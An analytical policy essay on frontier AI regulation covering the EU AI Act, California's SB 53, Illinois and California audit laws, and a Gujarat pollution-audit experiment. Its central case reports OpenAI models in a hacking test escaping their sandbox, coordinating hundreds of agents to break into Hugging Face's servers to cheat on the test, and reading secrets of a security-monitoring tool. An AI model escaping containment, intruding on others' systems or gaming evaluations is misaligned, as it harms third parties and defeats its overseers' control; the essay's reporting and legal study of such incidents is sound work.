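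Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face (the next section covers that intrusion). Google disclosed a similar case in September. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported this. On 9 October the European Commission also convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss models that had escaped control.

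On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its questions, which included whether the intrusions reached any organisation based in the EU.

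The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption covers the incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported similar doubts among legal experts a month earlier. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, because Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, and the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. But a company can reply that it meant to test its model in a sealed environment and that any contact with the real world was accidental.

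If the exemption covers these tests, Article 55 has a gap at the stage when a developer knows least about what its model can do. If it doesn't, developers have a legal reason to contain their tests properly.

The requests, replies and meeting so far are evidence of activity. A behaviour indicator would be a developer redesigning a test or holding back a release because of something the AI Office asked. Attributing such a change to the AI Office would still require care, because the companies had disclosed the escapes before the October requests and had their own reasons to prevent more.

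### What counts as a serious incident

Developers have to report only serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition suits the product-safety law that the Commission had in mind in 2021, because people usually notice a faulty robot when it hurts someone.

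The Act's definition of a serious incident suits frontier models less well because it leaves out most precursor events. A model that escapes its test environment but is stopped before it damages anything has not caused a serious incident under the Act. An intrusion into another company's computers is harder to classify, because lawyers could disagree about whether copying files counts as serious harm to property.

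The Code goes further than the legal definition by requiring signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. They must send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. The AI Office may therefore hear of an intrusion by OpenAI's model within a week, while Meta, which did not sign, could claim that the same kind of event falls outside the legal definition.

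The wording determines how much anyone can learn from the reports. In the earlier example, near misses fall from 40 a year to 20. If only one in twenty does enough damage to require a report, the AI Office sees reports fall from two a year to one. Even with no improvement, a year with one report or none would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask about near misses in its requests for information, but a count that depends on officials asking the right question each year is a poor way to measure a trend.

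### The Omnibus and the missing assessment

In November 2025, before most of the Act applied, the European Commission proposed to amend it. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would tie the start of the rules for high-risk systems to the availability of technical standards and relax some duties for smaller firms. The Commission supplied a staff working document instead of an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were "technical in nature", that they helped to carry out rules legislators had already agreed, and that there were no policy options worth comparing. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million.

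EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and eight other organisations called on Parliament to reject the deal that negotiators reached in May 2026. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) criticises the Commission for relying on "reality check" discussions with industry and providing no robust impact assessment for substantive changes. Under the deal, rules for high-risk uses such as those in education and policing start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028. The negotiators also banned AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. EDRi accepts that these harms are real, but objects that the ban was rushed and that the Act's review clause already provided a way to propose it.

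The Commission had a case for delay. The standards were late, which the Council of the European Union gives as a reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. A company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement before there is an agreed way to measure it. But the claim that there were no options to compare is hard to accept. The Commission could have compared a short delay with a long one, a fixed date with a conditional one, or either with interim guidance and no delay. It also estimated how much companies would save, but not how much harm the postponed rules might have prevented in the meantime. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights because the requirements stayed the same, even though they don't protect anyone during the delay.

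The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models largely unchanged. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* reports that the Greens in Parliament welcomed this. The Omnibus could still affect the duties through staffing. The Commission proposed that the AI Office oversee many applications that run on general-purpose models, and estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them from existing teams. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* notes that the deal lists exceptions where national authorities keep control. If recruitment falls behind, the AI Office will have to choose between supervising chatbots and examining frontier models.

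### What the review clause asks for

The Act's review clause, *Article 112*, sets out what the Commission must evaluate and when. The dates below are those of the original Act.

| Deadline | Subject of the review |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| 2 August 2028 | Supervision; the AI Office's powers and resources; transparency rules; energy standards for general-purpose models; voluntary codes for lower-risk systems |
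| 2 August 2029 | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs an AI agency |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

The yearly review comes closest to assessing danger. The European Commission's 2026 report on it described a method for judging levels of risk, but the lists under review concern uses of AI, such as recruitment, and leave out the duties in Article 55. The review of "voluntary codes" due in 2028 does not cover the Code of Practice either.

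Legislators named four matters that need specific attention in the four-yearly reports that begin in 2028: the resources of national authorities, the penalties that member states impose, existing technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. The first three are activity indicators and the fourth is economic, and none would fall if fewer people came to harm. The list omits serious incidents, which the Commission had put first among its indicators in 2021. The clause addresses harm only by requiring the Commission to take account of effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments.

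The Commission is still free to study harm, and the 2029 review of the whole Act is the natural place to do it. That report is due exactly three years after enforcement began, so officials will have to write most of it with less than the three years of data the Commission's own guidelines recommend.

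## California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face intrusion

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow those published practices, and report certain serious incidents. It does not give state officials powers comparable to those of the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents from a developer, examine its models and order them off the market. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and the state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion.

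### A law meant to produce evidence

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to rules that were not based on evidence of what AI systems can do. He then asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

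The experts called their approach "trust but verify". AI companies know more than anyone else about their own models, so the group wanted them to share that knowledge with policymakers and outside experts. Like Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, it cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking. The group also recommended a system for reporting harmful events, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, presented the expanded SB 53 as an application of the group's approach in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

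Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, explains what each part of the bill was for. Put together, the theory runs:

disclosure and incident reports → evidence about risks → officials check companies' claims → better policy → less harm

On this theory, the law can succeed before it reduces any harm. Early successes might include a report that officials could not otherwise have obtained, the discovery that a company's claim was wrong, or an amendment based on what legislators had learned. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the same rationale in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting the law into practice. They expect the evidence SB 53 produces to ease the tradeoff between regulating too early and waiting too long.

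A theory like this is hard to refute, because its defenders can describe almost any bad event as a lesson. But it would be seriously weakened if the state learned of an important event no sooner than the public did, or if officials received good evidence that nobody used.

Anthropic, which supported the bill, gave the committee a different theory, writing that many frontier developers already published safety policies but that competition could push them to cut back. A legal duty, it argued, would hold them all to the same requirement. But SB 53 does little to stop developers from cutting back, because a developer can weaken its framework at any time as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

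### What the legislature estimated

Legislators saw an estimate of the bill's cost to the state, but not of its benefits. In August 2025, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) estimated that the bill would cost the Department of Justice about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Planning a public computing cluster for researchers, which is also part of the bill, would cost another $2.5 million. The committee gave no figure for developers' costs or for the reduction in risk. The privacy committee described possible biological, chemical and cyber attacks at length, but did not estimate how much less likely the bill would make them.

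Even the $2 million figure soon went out of date, because it was based on the attorney general receiving the incident reports. Legislators later gave that job to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response.

A break-even calculation would have taken a few lines. Suppose the state spends $2 million a year and ten developers each spend $1 million on compliance, which is an invented figure. The smallest property loss the law treats as catastrophic is roughly $1 billion. To justify the $12 million, SB 53 would have to cut the annual probability of a disaster that size by 1.2 percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of 0.012 points would be enough. However, a law that works by producing evidence reduces risk mostly when people act on that evidence, and neither committee considered how likely legislators were to do so.

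### What developers have to do

SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
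| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish basic facts about each new model by the time of its release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Tell Cal OES about any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Tell Cal OES within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident; tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
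| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Do not punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers or violations; large developers also provide an anonymous internal channel |

The framework must describe how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside assessors. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. The main change from the voluntary commitments is that a large developer now violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year and a far smaller share for OpenAI.

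The least familiar of these duties is submitting internal-use summaries, which is required because a model can be dangerous inside the company that built it, months before any customer uses it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page sets out the duty for developers, and *SB 53* lets them submit the summaries confidentially. The public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

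The revenue test departs from the advice of the experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size because small developers can build powerful models. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Business groups quoted this warning when they asked for changes to the bill. Legislators kept the test and raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million. From 2027, the California Department of Technology will advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions.

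### The intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. The models left the environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but it had not told them to leave the test or to attack another company.

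The models ran as many agents, which communicated through a message board without human involvement. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, published by the local news site Mission Local, reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. At the same time, they got into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to a tool OpenAI used to monitor its security.

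Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. On 21 July, OpenAI announced what had happened, and *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported it the same day. More details came later from OpenAI and from outside investigators, whose work the next section covers. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

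If OpenAI took the warning signs reported by Axios into account when assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, it should have sent Cal OES a summary of the assessment. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the state had any warning.

### Applying the definition

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident and requires a report for any one of them.

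| Kind of incident | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury" | No known injury, and no report that the agents took model weights |
| Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The right kind of event, but nowhere near the scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no known injury |
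| A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The words "death or bodily injury" rule out the first and third kinds. For the second, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident that involves a model doing one of three things. Two of these, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control, fairly describe what OpenAI's agents did, but the damage was too small to meet the definition.

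The fourth kind does not require anyone to get hurt, so it is the only one under which OpenAI might have had to report. All three of its conditions are open to argument.

Breaking out of a test environment gets round a control but does not by itself deceive anyone. The agents sought the answers in order to cheat, though, and passing off stolen answers as their own work would deceive the people running the test. OpenAI could also say that it designed the test to elicit hacking, but the law's exception is for tests meant to elicit deception of the developer, and this one apparently was not. That hundreds of agents attacked a real company without being told to is fairly strong evidence that the risk of something worse had increased, but the law does not say how large an increase counts as material.

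Officials could reach their conclusion by finding any one of these conditions missing. That is one defensible reading, but the Institute for Law & AI, which studies AI regulation, considers the answer "far from clear".

An earlier draft would probably have covered the intrusion. In the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, loss of control counted if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", and deception counted even if it didn't increase catastrophic risk. A company whose private code had been copied and whose servers an intruder had controlled would have had a good case that it had suffered such damage. Legislators then narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. One change, listed in the committee's September analysis, limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The same analysis describes the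 reporting system as a way to identify potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes, but the system can't do much of that if it usually has to wait for an injury.

There was a reasonable case for narrowing the reporting requirement somewhat. Developers run tests to find out how models misbehave, so Cal OES would learn little from a report each time a model misbehaved in one. But legislators could have excluded misbehaviour that stays within a company's own test environment and still required a report when a model breaks into someone else's computers.

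### Demands for a wider trigger

Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. That bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors and, before they began training a model, to have safety protocols and a way to shut it down. It would therefore have applied at the stage when the intrusion happened, but nobody can say whether OpenAI's protocols would have been good enough to prevent it.

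OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This definition does not require an injury, so it would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It would not cover the agents' access to OpenAI's own secrets, because no third party was involved, but the company separately asked for stronger rules on internal security.

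The change in definition matters more than the extension to unreleased models, because SB 53 already applies to incidents involving any of a developer's frontier models, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development. An amendment that mentioned training but kept the words "death or bodily injury" would have made little difference in July.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make the request. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the technology executive Darren Kimura points out that smaller rivals may find new security rules harder to afford. OpenAI says its own improvements took substantial engineering work and delayed research. It also paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger controls. A safety law is supposed to cause this kind of change, but OpenAI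 made it after an embarrassing intrusion and after deciding that Astra had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. Its account does not link the pause to SB 53.

The attorney general has taken a more forceful approach by issuing OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). The subpoena could give the state much more information than an incident report would have, but it came only after the incidents were public.

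AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of California's 15 days. The shorter deadline could matter a great deal if an attack is still spreading, but only if the event meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident. California's privacy committee compared the two bills in 2025 and found that they defined such incidents in similar ways. The Institute for Law & AI is as unsure whether the July intrusion would trigger New York's law as it is about California's.

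California's legislators cut their maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and New York later made a similar cut. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, while the enacted law allows up to $1 million and $3 million.

The federal FRONTIER bill uses a broader definition. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and has four reporting triggers, three of which don't require any harm. The EU's Code of Practice also asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt.

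### A failed report or a useful lesson

The July intrusion is poor evidence that SB 53's reporting requirement works as intended. The Institute for Law & AI argues that compulsory reporting is useful because companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events. But by the state's own reading, the law didn't require disclosure in this case. Officials could learn what had happened because Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI chose to publish an account of it. Another victim might not have noticed, and OpenAI could then have traced the attack to its own models and kept quiet without breaking SB 53.

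A defender of the law can reply that it was meant to help the state learn, and that the state learned quickly. Within two months of OpenAI's announcement, legislators had held a hearing, OpenAI had asked for stricter rules, and Newsom had ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' task included recommending how to expand incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In December, Washenko reported that a bill called the Assure Act would extend the state's rules to model development (*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Because SB 53 already existed, critics could point to the exact wording that needed to change, and a state official was responsible for explaining why that wording did not apply.

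That is a real contribution, but smaller than the theory predicted. Policymakers were supposed to get the evidence through the law, but they got it through two companies' own decisions. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as well, Hugging Face would still have found the intruders, and OpenAI would probably still have had to explain itself. The publicity could easily have led to a hearing and new bills anyway. OpenAI may have been more open because it expected questions from the state, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

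The reporting step therefore failed its first serious test. It is still unclear whether the later step, from evidence to better policy, works. If legislators adopted a reporting trigger that covers intrusions without injuries, that would be some evidence that it does, especially if they drew on information that only the state had. If they leave the definition unchanged after such a prominent event, it will be hard to argue that less dramatic reports would have persuaded them to change it.

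### Checking what companies publish

In November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law provided no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators had removed a provision that would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030. Newsom himself said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

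The first year has mostly gone as the group predicted. In February, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI had rejected an allegation about its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. In September, the Midas Project, which had tracked the Seoul commitments, made a more detailed complaint. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that in May OpenAI published the framework SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of these releases.

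OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy that it describes as the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for hacking. But the Midas Project points out that this policy has no assessment for loss of control, the category that best describes what happened in July.

This is the best evidence so far that disclosure can let outsiders check a company. An outside group compared two sets of public documents and found that a score was missing, which it could not have done if OpenAI had published nothing. But the public documents don't show whether OpenAI assessed loss of control carefully without publishing the result or didn't assess it at all. To find out, the attorney general would have to use the state's general powers of investigation.

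The complaint also gives other developers a reason to make their promises less specific. OpenAI is open to this accusation because it promised numbered tiers in named categories. A company that had promised only to "consider relevant risks" would have been much safer from a lawsuit. If the state penalises companies only for breaking precise promises, lawyers may make the frameworks vaguer, and outsiders would then have less to check. Graders already found many of the voluntary frameworks too vague to test. Comparing successive versions of each company's framework would be a simple way to see whether they are getting vaguer.

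Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful about verification. They describe SB 53 as empowering government bodies to check what companies claim, but they also say California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They list basic questions the state still has to answer, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Their report is a guide for officials, not an evaluation of the law, and some of its writers helped design the approach. Cuéllar, for instance, co-led the expert group in 2025 and has since joined Anthropic. An admission that reporting needs to improve carries some weight when it comes from people so close to the law.

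### Whistleblowers

Employees could also tell the state what companies leave out. The expert group had noticed that the usual protections for employees who report their companies often cover only reports of illegal conduct. A company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might be taking a serious risk without breaking any law. SB 53 partly closes this gap by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework.

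The law's special protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so the law does not protect outside testers and auditors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises these changes for narrowing who qualifies.

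An ordinary engineer has some protection. California's general whistleblower law already covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a statute, and breaking a framework is now such a violation. But that law doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. Suppose an engineer outside the safety team had learned in July that OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, and that managers had decided to say nothing. On the state's reading, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, so the engineer could not have relied on a breach of that duty. The special protection for reporting dangers would not have applied to someone in that job either. The narrow definition of an incident therefore also weakens protection for whistleblowers, who might have disclosed what the company did not have to report.

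There is no public count yet of employees who have used these protections. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must report annually, in anonymous and aggregated form, on what covered employees have disclosed, and Cal OES must do the same for the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries. Unless developers reported other events, the first Cal OES report could list no incidents, even though three companies said during the year it covers that their models had hacked real systems.

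## Independent audits in Illinois and California

Even with SB 53 in place, the public cannot answer some questions without access to a developer's records, such as whether OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control. An auditor with that access might find out in a day. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California is creating a system for recognising qualified auditors, but does not require developers to use them.

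Supporters expect audits to reduce harm by two routes:

audit → false or mistaken claim found → developer corrects it → lower hazard → less harm

expected audit → more careful conduct → lower hazard → less harm

The second route could prevent more harm because it operates all year. But it depends on the first, since a developer has little reason to fear an auditor who never finds anything.

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on these bills, explains the theory by comparing AI auditors with accountants. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, it argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on their clients' figures, and that a single fraud can destroy a firm, as Enron's destroyed Arthur Andersen. But Andersen had approved Enron's accounts for years, so fear for its reputation had not been enough to prevent the fraud. In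 2000, Enron paid Andersen slightly more for consulting and other services than for auditing. After the collapse, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit.

An audit is useful only if the auditor has access, competence and financial independence from the developer, and if bad findings have consequences. Auditors will miss errors if they can't see the test logs or lack the expertise to understand them. An auditor who hopes the developer will hire them again may leave a known error out of the report. If the report does include the error, someone must be able to make the developer act on it.

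### What Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the law as very similar to those of California and New York except for its audits. Another law firm, Cooley, sees it as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to verification in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

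The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency, a narrower question than whether its models are safe. Developers must follow their own frameworks, so an auditor can verify that a company ran the tests it promised, but a company that promised little can pass easily. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor also has grounds to compare a company's public claims with its internal evidence. The audit does not have to cover whether the developer reported every critical safety incident, because that duty is in a different section.

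The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The law does not specify whether this includes the model itself. Running the model would let an auditor try a better test than the developer's, and it is hard to judge whether a test was any good from the report alone. Developers may also require auditors to work on site and may restrict note-taking.

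Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, but no state body approves them. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although frontier AI has no settled standards of its own.

The safeguards for the auditor's independence are weaker. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it can replace a critical one the following year or keep a friendly one for a decade. The rule for individuals on the audit team is even looser. The report must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the law does not expressly bar people with conflicts from taking part.

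The audit report must describe material deviations from the law, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. Neither office has an explicit right to the unredacted report, but the attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit, since the developer must keep a copy while a model is in use and for five years afterward.

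A developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. If it skipped the audit or broke its own framework, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law sets no penalty for an auditor who wrongly reports that a company has complied.

### California's voluntary verifiers

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The agency must set criteria for them by January 2028. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and work free from the control of the companies they assess. It must also set out how it will decide whether to suspend a verifier, for example over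 misrepresentations in an audit report or poor cybersecurity.

| Condition | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Reasonably necessary" materials, perhaps not the model | No right of access |
| Competence | Auditor must show relevant experience; no state approval | State designates verifiers and can suspend them |
| Independence | No financial interests or result-based fees; developer chooses and pays | No result-based fees or control by the client; developer chooses and pays |
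| Consequences | Redacted public report; penalties if the attorney general sues and wins | A court may take the audit into account |

SB 813 therefore does more than the Illinois law to ensure that auditors are competent, but much less to ensure that they get access, because no developer has to hire a verifier. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

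A developer's main incentive to volunteer is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early draft would have gone much further and granted civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Companies would then have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law gives them less reason to do that, but also less reason to volunteer at all. As with voluntary pollution programmes, the developers that do volunteer may be those whose audits would find the fewest problems.

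A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and, according to the Transparency Coalition, bans unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Moses points out that it also does not require anyone to hire an auditor. The two states' laws could still work together. A developer that needs an audit for Illinois could hire a verifier that California has designated, and journalists could ask a developer that chose someone else to explain why.

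Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought the agency's deadline for the verifiers' criteria forward to 1 May 2027. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on four possible changes to the law. Under the first three, verifiers could work inside large developers' labs, check the documents that SB 53 requires, and confirm that a "kill switch" for frontier models works. The fourth would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover events like those of the summer. The order binds state agencies, so it does not itself require any developer to be audited.

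Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. The agency had consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

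This would address two weaknesses in the Illinois law. An auditor could measure a company against a standard the company had not written, and could find a problem before release instead of at the next yearly audit. The consequences could also be much more serious. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

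None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). According to Washenko, the Assure Act would place outside auditors in major AI companies. Legislators will have to decide who chooses and who pays those auditors, and there is unusually good evidence that these decisions matter.

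### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat used to have an audit system much like the one Illinois has adopted. Industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the state regulator, they ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants, randomly assigning 233 to a reformed system and leaving the rest under the old one.

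In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Independent technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, in what were called backchecks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that they reported the numbers their clients needed. If all the violations they reported were real, then 52 of every 93 plants that passed, more than half, were over the limit.

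The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better recruitment can't explain the difference. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual variation between plants. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which were also the plants the regulator was most likely to punish.

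Few studies of regulation trace an effect from the design of a measure to the hazard itself, as this one does. However, the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so nobody can tell which change produced most of the effect. A government that copied only the cheapest change might get a weaker result.

### Auditing models instead of chimneys

Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, but AI auditors still have a financial reason to please the developers who decide whether to renew their contracts. The state could remove this pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on developers. The law already makes large developers share the cost of administering it, so Illinois has a way to collect the money.

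Backchecks are harder to copy. An inspector in Gujarat could put a second probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no instrument measures the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. If two competent auditors disagree about that probability, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong, and years without a disaster won't either.

Much of an AI auditor's work, though, concerns facts that someone else could check again, such as whether the developer ran the promised test before release, whether the published score matches the log, and whether the safeguards were switched on. A second look at the records might reveal a fault like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. A second team could also repeat a test on a saved copy of the same model, allowing for some variation between runs. Such backchecks could keep auditors honest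 about facts, even though they can't validate a judgement about catastrophic risk. But auditors might then concentrate on facts because backcheckers look at those, and neglect the judgement that matters most.

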